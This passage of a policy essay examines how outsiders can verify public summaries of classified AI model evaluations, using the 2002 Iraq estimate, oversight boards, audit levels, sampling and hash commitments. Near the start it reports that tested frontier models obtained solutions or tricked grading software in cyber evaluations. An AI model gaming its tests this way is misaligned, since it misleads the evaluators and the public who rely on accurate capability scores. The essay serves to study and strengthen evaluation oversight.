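The case also assumes that the issuer is competent and candid. Even competent testers make mistakes, and some of the best evidence of this comes from their own work. CAISI built a tool to search its old test transcripts for cheating, checked the results by hand, and found models that had obtained the solutions or tricked the grading software. In July 2026, UK AISI measured attempted cheating in cyber tests at rates from 7.8% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The institute warned that cheating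 could make evaluations overstate a model's ability. Both agencies deserve credit for publishing these findings, but readers of an earlier summary based on a score inflated by cheating would have had no way to notice.

Finally, someone other than the issuer must have access to the evidence and be able to check the summary against it. This is the most important premise, because without such a check the public has to rely on the issuer's honesty. Under the American framework, as Londoño complained, people outside the process have to take the word of the White House and the companies.

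### Three objections

The most obvious objection is that the issuer chooses what to leave out. Suppose an agency runs ten independent tests on a dangerous model, and each has a 50% chance of giving a reassuring result. An official who can choose which three results to publish will be able to present three true, reassuring results about 95% of the time, compared with 12.5% if the agency had named the three tests beforehand.

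If the agency decides what the summary must contain before it runs the tests, readers can see when a result is missing. A fixed format gives less control over the wording, because an editor can still turn a tentative judgement into a definite one.

Critics also object that readers of a summary cannot detect errors. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), including co-authors from UK AISI, show in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* how much a pass-or-fail score can hide. They examined a test in which AI agents handle airline customers' requests. On a strict measure requiring success in all five attempts, errors and ambiguities in the tasks had hidden nearly half of the leading agents' ability. They also found cases in which agents overcharged or over-refunded customers by more than double the correct amount. A score for completed tasks need not show how much damage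 an agent does along the way.

Faults in grading software are rarely obvious. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) concludes that they produce plausible numbers, and it gives an example that would fit Model B. In some tests, the grader runs only when the agent ends its session in the expected way. If the agent ends it differently, the system usually records the missing grade as a failure. The NSA's ten failures could all be missing grades recorded this way.

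Errors can also inflate scores. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that a ready-made agent supplied with a popular test had real test questions among its worked examples. The researchers discovered this only when they analysed the logs after evaluating the agent.

Most readers would not have found these errors even with the logs. The testers and researchers found them because they looked for them. An agency can do the same and publish what it learned. It could write, "We read all ten transcripts. In eight the model ran out of ideas, and in two it refused to continue." That would reveal no attack technique. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes the refusals and tool faults that UK AISI found when it reviewed 6,390 transcripts in this way. This approach works well for honest errors, but not when an agency would rather not look for them.

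A third worry is that a reassuring summary will stop people from asking further questions. Some experimental evidence supports this. *The Secrecy Heuristic* reports three experiments on American foreign policy in which people gave secret information more weight than public information and rated government documents higher in quality when they were secret. If this carries over to AI, readers will find "a classified evaluation found no danger" more convincing than the same finding from a public test. They should probably find it less convincing, since fewer people have had a chance to catch a mistake.

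Anonymous officials can have a similar effect. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) describes two national survey experiments in which messages from unnamed officials raised support for covert action more than messages with a name attached. Neither experiment involved AI tests, so we can only guess how large any effect would be there. The results are still a reason for an agency to name the official who approved its summary.

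A summary that lists its omissions shows readers what to ask next, which would be harder to work out if officials published nothing. Londoño takes the opposite view of the White House framework and thinks a framework that raises more questions than it answers is worse than none. That goes too far, because a secret review can still lead a developer to repair a flaw before release. But a secret review gives the public no reason for confidence, and officials shouldn't cite it as one.

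### How false reassurance changes a reader's risk

Suppose 20 out of 100 models are dangerous. The agency publishes a reassuring summary for each of the 80 safe ones. It also publishes reassuring summaries for some of the dangerous models, either because the testers missed the danger or because officials played it down.

| Share of dangerous models that get a reassuring summary | Safe models with one | Dangerous models with one | Chance that a reassured reader faces a dangerous model |
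|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 | 1 | 1.2% |
| 50% | 80 | 10 | 11% |
| 100% | 80 | 20 | 20% |

The chance is 0.2*q* / (0.8 + 0.2*q*), where *q* is the share in the left-hand column. In the last row the summary is useless, because the risk is 20% whether or not the reader has seen it.

The summary could be identical in all three rows, so a reader can't tell which row applies by reading it more carefully. A reader who thinks the three are equally likely should put the risk at about 11%.

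Better testing makes summaries only slightly more reliable if officials misreport the results. Suppose 20 of 100 models are dangerous, and the 80 safe ones all get reassuring summaries. Testers miss 5% of the dangerous models, and officials publish reassuring summaries for half of those the testers catch. The chance that a model with a reassuring summary is dangerous is then 11.6%. Perfect testing would lower it only to 11.1%. If, in addition to perfect testing, someone with access to the evidence caught four out of five false reassurances before publication, two would remain among 82 summaries, and the chance would drop to 2.4%.

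The 20% share of dangerous models is an assumption, and nobody knows the real figure. If only two models in 100 were dangerous, a reader who trusted summaries that called every model safe would still be right 98% of the time. An agency could build up an excellent record without its tests ever detecting a dangerous model.

### Claims that readers can and cannot verify

Economists have studied when people should believe an interested party who knows more than they do. The answer depends heavily on whether people can verify what that party tells them.

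Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed a salesman who may hide facts about a product but cannot lie about them, and a buyer who can tell when he is hiding something. A salesman with the best possible results will show them. Buyers then infer that any salesman who stays silent has something worse, so the one with the second-best results gains by showing his too. The same reasoning applies to each lower result in turn, until only the worst results remain hidden. Buyers therefore assume the worst about anyone who is silent, and this suspicion is enough to force full disclosure.

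Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, as the official with ten test results would.

Classification interferes with this reasoning because officials can have a legitimate reason for silence. If 20 of 100 evaluations have alarming results, security might require the agency to withhold half of those 20 and half of the other 80. If officials also choose to hide the remaining 10 alarming results, the public hears nothing about 60 evaluations, of which 20 are alarming. A reader who assumed the worst about each silence would be wrong two times out of three. Officials can therefore hide bad results among those withheld for good reasons, unless someone with access confirms the reason for each omission.

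*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models communication without any verification. An informed sender can claim anything without penalty, and the receiver knows that the sender's interests differ somewhat from his own. Precise claims are therefore not credible, and the sender can only indicate a broad range in which the truth lies. Communication becomes more informative as the two sides' interests get closer.

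A standard example in this literature shows how quickly information disappears. Suppose a model's danger is rated from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely, and the agency wants the public to believe a figure five points below the truth. Both sides prefer smaller errors, and their losses rise with the square of the error. If readers trusted exact figures, the agency would always subtract five points, and readers would learn to add them back. At most, the agency can credibly convey which of three ranges the true figure falls in: 0–53, 53–87 or 87–100. If it wanted to lower the figure by 25 points or more, it could credibly convey nothing.

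When an agency prefers calm, its reassuring summaries are the hardest to interpret, because they could reflect more than half the range of possible findings. A warning goes against the agency's own interest, so readers can take it fairly literally.

Both models assume that readers know the agency's leanings and draw the right conclusions from them. If people instead trust secret information more because it is secret, an agency could mislead them more easily than in either model.

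An actual summary mixes claims that outsiders can check, such as a score on a public test like ExploitBench once they can obtain the model, with claims they can't, such as "moderate cyber capability" on a classified benchmark. An agency that wants people to believe the classified results should publish as many checkable claims as it can, since a reader who finds those accurate has some reason to trust the rest.

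### The Iraq estimate of October 2002

The United States has used a public summary of secret findings to inform a vote on war. In September 2002, senators on the Intelligence Committee asked the CIA's director, George Tenet, for a National Intelligence Estimate, the intelligence agencies' most authoritative joint assessment, on Iraq's weapons. Officials finished the classified text within weeks and published an unclassified white paper in October. Congress authorised the war that month, and the invasion began in March 2003. Investigators later found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

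The Los Angeles Times article *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* compared passages from the document's two versions side by side when the Senate committee published its inquiry in July 2004.

| Subject | Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Making chemical weapons | "We assess" that Iraq has begun again | Iraq has begun again |
| Chemical stockpile | Little specific information; probably at least 100 tonnes, possibly as much as 500 | Probably a few hundred tonnes; no mention of the lack of information |
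| Delivering biological weapons | By bombs, missiles, aerial sprayers and covert operatives | The same list, with the words "potentially against the U.S. homeland" added |
| Drones | Probably meant to deliver biological agents; the Air Force's intelligence director disagrees | The dissent is missing |

The committee concluded that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgements to a public that could not see the original. It also noted that the Air Force's intelligence office had primary responsibility for analysing drones. President Bush cited the threat from Iraqi drones in a televised speech that same month.

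Officials told committee staff that phrases such as "we assess" had been removed for purely stylistic reasons, because the white paper was to represent the whole government. Tenet could not say who had added the words about the homeland. Senator Jay Rockefeller, the committee's vice-chairman, pointed out that the changes all made Iraq look more dangerous. Careless editing would have made some claims milder and others stronger.

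The white paper was not quite a summary of the estimate either, because officials had begun writing it separately in May 2002 and later merged the two. According to Prados, in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, a draft existed in July, two months before Congress insisted on an estimate. This is a strong reason to start a summary from the full report.

The white paper mentioned one disagreement, over whether aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy were for enriching uranium. But it attributed the doubts only to "some" specialists, so readers could not tell that the doubters included the Energy Department's experts on enrichment. A summary of an AI evaluation can leave out the names of dissenters, but it should state their expertise. Dissent from two of seven reviewers, for example, means much more if those two were the only specialists in network security.

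This example weakens the case for summaries. Members of Congress deciding on a war needed to know how sure the analysts were, as well as what they had concluded. The caveat about the stockpile may have been cut for security, since Iraq would have learned from it how little the CIA knew. But officials told the committee that "we assess" was dropped for style, and keeping those words would not have exposed a source.

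The issuer was neither fully candid nor fully competent. Kerr (2004), in *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES*, reports the committee's finding that the main judgements in the classified estimate were overstated or unsupported by the underlying intelligence. A reader who compared the white paper with the estimate would have found the doubts that the white paper left out, but would still have reached the wrong conclusion. A reviewer of an AI evaluation therefore has to compare the summary with the full report, and the report with the transcripts.

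Members of Congress could check the white paper against the classified version before they voted. Bob Graham, the Intelligence Committee's chairman, read the classified version and voted against the war, but he was not free to tell voters everything the white paper had left out. The committee's findings reached the public 21 months after the white paper and 16 months after the invasion. They might never have appeared. Tenet had resisted writing the estimate, and without it the distortions would have been much harder to detect, according to a press account reproduced by Global Policy Forum.

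Secrecy also slowed the public's attempts to check. National Security Archive's *CIA Whites Out Controversial Estimate on Iraq Weapons* (2004) describes the CIA's June 2004 reply to a FOIA request for the estimate. Only 14 of the 93 pages had any text, and nearly all of that text was already public. According to news accounts, the CIA first proposed cutting about half the text of the Senate report. After a month of argument, it settled for 16%.

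The Iraq estimate is a single case, and people remember it because it went so badly. Nobody has counted the public summaries that matched their classified originals, so we can't infer from the Iraq estimate how often officials mislead. It does show that they can mislead with small edits, most of which can't be detected from the public text. AI evaluations have one advantage, which is that anyone with the right skills can run their own tests on a model once it is on sale.

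### Relying on people who can see the rest

If most people can never see the underlying material, someone has to examine it on their behalf. In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, develops this idea for the government's own use of AI in defence and intelligence. The two boxes are the secrecy of national security decisions and the difficulty of understanding how an AI system reaches its results.

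Classification and the difficulty of explaining a model's behavior both affect the testing of commercial models. Testers can record that Model B failed ten times without being able to explain why, so they can't rule out that a different prompt would have worked. Declassifying the whole report would let the public read the results, but it wouldn't explain the failures.

Deeks wants accountability to come from surrogates, her term for people who can see secrets on the public's behalf. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, an article drawn from her book, she lists Congress, the courts, government lawyers, inspectors general and whistleblowers, and warns that there is "no one silver bullet". She proposes a law that would restrict high-risk uses of AI, require reports to Congress like those for covert operations, and create a joint committee on AI. She also wants the executive branch to explain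 publicly why it uses AI and how it tests the systems. Under her approach, a thin public summary can be acceptable if the surrogates get the full evidence and understand it.

Faiza Patel works at the Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for civil liberties. In *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* (2025), she admires Deeks's book but questions whether legislators and their staff have the expertise to judge such material. She adds that reports modelled on those for covert operations suit distinct events, while many AI systems run all the time. She also fears that the public explanations Deeks wants could be boilerplate.

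Her point about distinct events is weaker for evaluations before release, which have a start, an end and usually a decision. The danger of boilerplate is greater. An agency could satisfy a vague duty to explain itself by writing that it "tests all models rigorously", so a duty to publish needs to list the required contents.

Patel also thinks that officials could release more than people generally assume. She points to redacted surveillance-court opinions, which have shown the public how certain programmes work and whether agencies obeyed the rules. She expects detailed disclosures to help inside the agencies too, by giving more influence to the internal watchdogs who help prepare them. The precedent of the court opinions fits technical results less well, but it weakens the claim that nothing can be published about a classified subject.

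Even a surrogate with full access has to report something to the public. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) consider how outside evaluators who work inside AI companies should report. They compare publishing nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, and a detailed report, and they think a bare statement provides very limited accountability. The public has barely that much information about the government's review of OpenAI's Astra, and it comes from the company.

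Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators say whether any redactions are material to their conclusions. In the statement on Model B, evaluators might write: "We have left out two pages on attack techniques. Nothing in them would change a reader's view of the result." This would be very useful to readers who can't see the two pages, but of little use if the official who approved the model's release wrote it.

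## Having outsiders check the summary

An outsider needs a security clearance and enough time to compare a summary with the full report. Comparing the report with the testers' logs also requires technical skill, and repeating the test requires access to the model, suitable tasks and a lot of computing power. Congressional committees could do some of this, but few have the staff.

### Who could do it

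| Checker | Who appoints and pays it | What it may read | Can it publish disagreement? | How it can be obstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | At large agencies, the president appoints and the Senate confirms; Congress provides the money | Its own agency's records | Yes, without classified passages | The president can dismiss the inspector general; the Secretary of War can stop an audit in that department on security grounds |
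| Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency | The president appoints its head for 15 years, usually from a list that congressional leaders recommend; Congress pays | Most agency records, with weaker rights over intelligence | Yes, usually with the agency's reply | Agencies can delay, or call the subject intelligence |
| Standing board with clearances | The president and Senate appoint; Congress pays | Whatever its statute allows | Yes, including minority views | The president can dismiss members or leave seats empty |
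| Cleared academics | Usually the agency under review | What the agency shows them | Only after the agency has reviewed the text | The agency can end the contract or the access |
| Private auditor | Usually the company under review | What the company shows it; secrets only with government permission | Only if the contract allows | The company can limit access or hire someone else |
| Foreign institute | Its own government | The model, if the developer agrees; American secrets only if officials share them | Yes, for its own results | Officials can withhold the test, and developers the model |

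An inspector general has good access, but only within one agency. If CAISI and the NSA share an evaluation, the Commerce Department's inspector general can demand CAISI's records and the NSA's can demand the rest, so the two would have to agree on a joint review. Inspectors general's jobs are also less secure than they once seemed. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires.

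A president can't dismiss the head of the GAO, which belongs to the legislative branch. However, the GAO can't sue for records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence. Officials might try to use that exception for the NSA's benchmark, but this would contradict any earlier statement to the intelligence committees that testing a commercial model was not an intelligence activity.

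Academics could supply the technical skill that many auditors lack, as do the special advocates in Britain's closed hearings. JASON, a group made up largely of university scientists, has advised the US government on secret technical questions since 1960. In 2019 the Pentagon ended the contract that supported it, and the group survived because the nuclear weapons agency gave it a new one. An agency that dislikes its reviewers' conclusions could end their work by ending their contract.

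A foreign institute doesn't depend on the American agency for money. The Associated Press puts CAISSI's annual budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's, which implies that the British institute has roughly $80 million a year. UK AISI could test the same model on its own cyber range without seeing the NSA's tasks. But the two governments wrote the Kimi K3 assessment together, so it was not an independent check on either government. Britain also relies on American intelligence and has reason to avoid a public quarrel.

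Small samples would make even a frank disagreement hard to interpret. Suppose the NSA reports no successes in ten attempts and UK AISI reports four in ten on an equally difficult range. If the true success rate were the same in both tests, a gap at least that large would occur about 9% of the time. If UK AISI had five successes, the probability would be about 3%. UK AISI should therefore plan more than ten attempts if it wants to contradict the NSA with any confidence.

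### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

The closest American precedent for a standing board is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB). Congress established it after the September 11 attacks to review whether counterterrorism programmes protect privacy and civil liberties. Under *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, the board has five members, including a full-time chair, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The president appoints them for six-year terms with the Senate's consent.

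The board can read all relevant executive branch records, including classified ones, except those of covert operations. If agency staff unreasonably refuse a request, the agency's head must make sure the board gets what it needs. To obtain records from a private company, the board must ask the attorney general for a subpoena. The attorney general has 30 days to issue it or explain the refusal in writing, and must then tell the Judiciary Committees about any refusal. The board must include minority views in its regular reports and publish as much as classification allows.

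Officials had publicly credited NSA surveillance with helping to disrupt dozens of terrorist plots. The board used these powers to examine the classified record of one NSA programme, the mass collection of call records. In January 2014 it reported that it had found no threat to the United States in which those records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Three members concluded that the programme lacked a legal basis, and the other two published their disagreement.

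Trump pushed out the board's three Democratic members in early 2025, leaving only Beth Williams, a Republican. The board needs three members for a quorum. Two of the Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. According to The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*, Judge Reggie Walton ruled in their favour that May. He wrote that an unlimited power to dismiss members would make them "beholden to the very authority" they were supposed to oversee. The D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended his order while it considered the case.

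The Supreme Court then made such lawsuits harder to win when it held in June 2026 that Congress could not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the ruling rests on the commission's executive powers, such as issuing binding rules and suing in federal court. PCLOB has neither power, which gives its former members a better argument, but its statute does not say that the president needs a reason to dismiss a member.

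*Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that their lawyer told the appeals court in November that Congress had shown its intention in other ways, by moving the board out of the president's executive office and deleting a crucial clause from its statute. As far as is publicly known, the court has not yet ruled.

The board still publishes because a policy its members adopted in October 2024 lets staff finish some work without a quorum. PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) came out this way in April. Section 702 lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, and the FBI can search the collection for information about Americans. The full board had approved the project but never voted on the report. Staff received classified briefings, persuaded agencies to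 declassify some material, and gave Congress a longer secret version.

The board still had access to secrets after losing its other members, but it no longer had the people most likely to disagree in print. The report's executive summary highlights an 87% fall in the FBI's searches for Americans' information, from 57,094 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025. The number for 2024 was 5,518, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026), so searches rose by about a third in 2025. A sympathetic review on a law blog, The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), said the searches had "continued to drop". A dissenting member might have insisted that the summary include the 2024 figure.

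Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Nextgov that this was "not a real PCLOB report" because the board was meant to have several members and be independent. That is a fair complaint about the process, but it doesn't make the findings false. The Justice Department's inspector general had reviewed the same FBI searches in October 2025 and also concluded that widespread improper searching appeared to have stopped. PCLOB's staff have since criticised the FBI in a report which, according to PCLOB's *Events and Press* page, found that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats "lacks rigor and clarity".

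The board could not take on AI evaluations without a change in the law, since its work is limited to terrorism. Its quorum rule would also be a problem for an AI board modeled on it. The Congressional Research Service suggests quorum rules as one way for Congress to limit a president's control over an agency. They suit an agency that regulates companies, because it can't make new rules when it has too few members. But a watchdog without a quorum may be unable to publish criticism, so a president could silence it by dismissing members. The remaining members of an AI board should be able to publish without a quorum, with the number of empty seats noted on the cover.

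### What a checker can learn from the model

Clearance to read a report does not include access to the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access for outside evaluators. The levels combine access to the model with information about it, and the time allowed is a third consideration. The table applies the levels to the invented Model B, which the NSA says failed all ten attempts to break into a company network.

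| Level | What the checker gets | What it could confirm | What it could not confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Can send prompts and read the answers; minimal information | Whether Model B succeeds at the checker's own tasks | How close it came when it failed, and often why it failed |
| AL2 | Can also see some internal signals, such as the probability of each next word; substantial information | Whether a successful step was unlikely or nearly impossible, and how the result compares with the developer's tests | Whether extra training would bring out a hidden ability |
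| AL3 | Can see all the internals and retrain the model; comprehensive information | Whether the extra training it tried makes the attack possible | That no other method would |

The probabilities in AL2 matter because rare successes are easy to miss. If Model B gets one crucial step right 1% of the time, it would fail all ten attempts about 90% of the time. If the step is a short command, a checker could read the 1% directly instead of running hundreds of attempts. This works less well for a long attack, because the model can reach the same goal in many ways.

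Outside evaluators can be as short of time as they are of access. Charnock and colleagues note that UK AISI and the research group Apollo had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Evaluators with more than 20 working days could design their own tests, fix faults and run them again.

The paper argues that companies can probably control the risk of leaks with temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and interfaces that let evaluators study a model without copying it. These are sensible protections for trade secrets, but a leak of the NSA's attack techniques could do much more harm. Officials will therefore want stricter controls, and they may be right.

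None of the three levels is enough to check the NSA's own work. A checker at AL3 could learn a great deal about Model B but would need the logs to find out that the NSA's software had crashed in six attempts. The terms of any review should therefore list the evaluation records a checker will receive as well as its access to the model.

### How much assurance an audit gives

Readers also need to know how far a checker had to trust the people it was checking. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of AI companies. Miles Brundage, the lead author, works at AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits. The same scale can describe a review of a government test:

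- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. The auditor examines a particular system and relies heavily on what it is given. It could confirm that a summary matches the report the NSA supplied, but not that the NSA supplied every report.
- **AAL-2** adds more non-public information and a look at the whole organisation. The auditor could interview testers and search for missing runs, which would expose many careless omissions. A determined agency could still hide some.
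- **AAL-3** would leave fewer assumptions unchecked. An auditor could verify much of what the agency told it, though some room for deception would remain.
- **AAL-4** would let the auditor rule out any deception serious enough to change the conclusion.

The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It considers the top two levels technically and organisationally impossible for now. An intelligence agency would be an especially hard case because it can decide which records an auditor has a need to know about. No outside reviewer can yet honestly assure the public that the NSA has hidden nothing important.

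A reviewer can still state what it did: "We compared this summary with the full report and the logs of all ten attempts. We did not see the test plan." Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. If the developer updates Model B a month later, the reviewer should mark its statement as out of date.

A company that pays its auditor can look for a lenient one, so the paper calls for disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms, waiting periods before people move between auditors and companies, and research into other ways to pay auditors. An agency that hires its own reviewers can also look for lenient ones.

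### The December deadline for company auditors

On December 3, 2026, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company must also form an internal team to monitor safety by then, and "will aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance by January 31, 2027. The commitments carry out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Trump and company leaders signed in September.

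Oddly, the companies' minimum standards for internal controls are due on January 31, a month after the auditors are due to start. An auditor who starts on time will begin before the company has settled the standards it must meet.

These auditors have no stated right to see the government's results. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes passages of the accord that call for them to assess whether a company's own controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". They report to a committee of the company's board. The quoted passages do not mention the NSA's benchmark or a report to the public. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the accord also creates no government-appointed auditor and sets no single test method.

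An auditor with a security clearance could read the NSA's finding on a model only if officials agreed that the auditor needed to. The company may know the finding but be unable to share it. The auditor could still compare the company's own tests with a public summary of the government's. If the company's engineers had seen Model B break into a defended network, the auditor would have good reason to ask about the NSA's ten failures. Under the accord, that question would go to the board committee, and voters might never hear of it.

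The Associated Press reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI can limit what outside evaluation firms see and can do without their evaluations. The administration had not said how it would monitor the accord. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group that works on technology, asked what role government testing would play if companies were also hiring their own evaluators. An auditor who checks a company's controls can find a broken safeguard, but someone else has to check whether the NSA described its own test accurately.

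### Checking a sample

A reviewer may not have time to check every summary. Suppose an agency has published 40 summaries, four of them misleading, and a reviewer checks ten at random. The reviewer misses all four only if they are among the 30 unchecked summaries, which has a probability of (30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37), or about 30%. The chance of finding at least one is therefore about 70%.

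| How the sample is chosen | Chance that it contains at least one of the four |
|---|---|
| 10 at random from all 40 | 70% |
| 20 at random from all 40 | 95% |
| 10 at random from 20 reassuring summaries, if all four misleading ones are reassuring | 96% |
| 5 picked by an agency that avoids the four, then 5 at random from the other 35 | 48% |
| 10 picked by an agency that avoids the four | 0% |

If the agency chooses all ten, a clean result gives almost no evidence about the other 30. Officials could also defeat the review by declaring ten summaries too sensitive to check, including the four misleading ones, and letting the reviewer draw freely from the rest. Any summary an agency excludes should therefore count as unchecked in the published result, or go to another reviewer with the right clearance.

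The table also assumes that a reviewer recognises every misleading summary in the sample. If the reviewer lacks technical help and spots each one only half the time, the 70% falls to about 42%. More expertise can help as much as a larger sample.

Even if all ten summaries in an honestly drawn random sample are sound, several of the other 30 could easily be misleading. If nine of the full 40 were misleading, a random ten would miss them all about 5% of the time. A reviewer who reports "no problems in ten of 40" should add that the sample cannot rule out a problem rate of around one in five.

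The agency should publish a numbered list of all its evaluations before anyone draws the sample, because an evaluation that isn't on the list can't be chosen. Officials should finish the summaries before the draw, which could perhaps use the numbers from a public lottery. If they knew the sample in advance, they could summarize only those ten carefully.

### A fingerprint for a secret report

A reviewer must also be sure that officials have not rewritten the report since they published the summary. A cryptographic commitment, in which the agency publishes a hash or "fingerprint" of the report, would expose a rewrite. For a secret text, the commitment should include a random value:

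1. Officials finish the report and save it as one file that nobody may change.
2. A computer generates a long random value, for example 256 random bits, and officials store it with the report under the same protection.
3. They join the random value to the file and run both through a standard hash function such as SHA-256. The result is a string of 64 letters and digits.
4. They publish the string with the summary, the evaluation's number and the date. Outside archives keep copies, so that the agency can't quietly replace it.
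5. When officials declassify the report, they release the original file and the random value.
6. Anyone can repeat the calculation. If the new string matches the published one, the file is the one officials committed to.

The random value stops outsiders from guessing the contents. Suppose the secret file held only the sentence "Model B scored 41 out of 100". Without the random value, anyone who guessed the wording could compute the fingerprint for each of the 101 possible scores in less than a second and see which one matched. With 256 random bits added, there are far too many combinations to try.

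If officials publish a fingerprint for each part of the report, each part also needs its own random value. A committee's staff, an inspector general and a judge can use the fingerprints long before declassification to check that they have all received the same version.

If officials lose the random value, nobody can check the match, so an inspector general should hold a copy. A published fingerprint also reveals that a report exists, which would matter if the agency wanted to refuse to confirm or deny it. After December's news that AI models had found weaknesses in some encryption, a cautious agency could publish fingerprints from two different hash functions, though there is no public evidence that the discoveries affect SHA-256.

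A fingerprint can match a report that is false or incomplete. If the NSA left six software crashes out of its report, the fingerprint would still match. An agency could also write a reassuring version and an alarming one, publish a fingerprint of each, and later reveal whichever suited it. Allowing only one fingerprint for each numbered evaluation would prevent this, but officials could still leave a test off the list, so a reviewer has to compare the list with the testers' computer records.

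### Proving that a test took place

Some researchers want to go further and have a computer generate a proof of how it produced a score. An agency could then show that a specific model got that score on a specific test, without revealing the test questions or the model's weights. Charnock and colleagues discuss two techniques that could help.

A secure enclave is a sealed area of a computer chip. The agency loads its test, the developer loads its model, and neither should be able to see the other's files. The chip runs the agreed program and signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program. If the program also records fingerprints of the model and the test, a reader can tell that the score did not come from a different model.

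According to Charnock and colleagues, enclaves are still burdensome to operate and require all parties to be online at the same time. The protection can also fail if someone tampers with the machine. In 2025 security researchers with physical access to the server used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from leading enclave systems. An attacker with such a key could forge an attestation. This is a serious weakness if the agency under review owns the server, so a third party should run the server.

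A zero-knowledge proof uses mathematics instead of a sealed chip to let one party convince another that a calculation gave a certain result, without revealing the private data used. For large models, producing the proof takes far more computing than the calculation itself. Charnock and colleagues think the tools must become more efficient before anyone can use them reliably at scale.

Both techniques suit a fixed set of questions better than a cyber range. In a range such as "The Last Ones", the outcome also depends on the simulated machines and the tools the model uses. A proof that covered only the model's calculations would miss a fault in the network. Even a proof of the whole run could confirm only that the computer followed its instructions. If the grading program counted a crash as a failure, the score would be wrong but the proof would still be valid.

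## Writing disclosure duties into law

A reviewer can compare a summary with the full report only if an agency publishes the summary and lets the reviewer see the report. No federal law requires American officials to do either for an AI evaluation. California, New York and the European Union have passed disclosure laws, and Congress has several bills before it, but nearly all their duties apply to AI companies.

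### Laws on companies' own reports

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments, the results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

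Under the White House framework, a company doesn't have to disclose that a government review took place. SB 53 might require it to, because an agency that tests a model before release is a third party in the ordinary sense. But the developer must summarise only the results of assessments under its own plan. If the NSA reached a different result, California law does not require the developer to report it.

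New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, but gave developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, rather than California's 15 days. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a guide to the new rules from the law firm Baker McKenzie.

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can show they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed and Meta refused to sign. Signatories normally give the EU's AI Office a full report on a model's risks by the time they release it.

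| Question | California and New York | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the full result? | No one automatically; California gets regular summaries of risks from models used inside the company | The EU AI Office |
| What must the developer publish, and when? | A risk plan, and a report on each new model by its release | A "summarised version" of the risk report, if needed to assess or reduce the risks |
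| Who decides on redactions? | The developer | The developer |
| Must the developer explain them? | Yes, their "character and justification", as far as security allows | No |
| Does it keep the full text? | Yes, for at least five years | Yes, for at least ten years |
| How does the law treat classified results? | No specific rule; developers may redact for national security | Officials must protect any they receive; national security remains a matter for member states |
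| Who can enforce the duty? | The state attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York | The European Commission, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A European regulator can compare a company's public summary with the full text, which no Californian official routinely receives. But Californian readers, unlike European ones, learn what kind of material is missing from the public version and why.

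Neither system gives outsiders a reliable way to learn what a government found. A state can't order a federal agency to publish anything. The Code asks companies to include outside evaluators' reports in what they send the AI Office, but only where existing confidentiality duties allow, so an American company would have to leave out a classified NSA finding. The European Commission can test a model itself, but the AI Act doesn't require it to publish the result. The Commission does have to publish a list of the models that fall under the extra rules, while no such list exists for the NSA's secret threshold.

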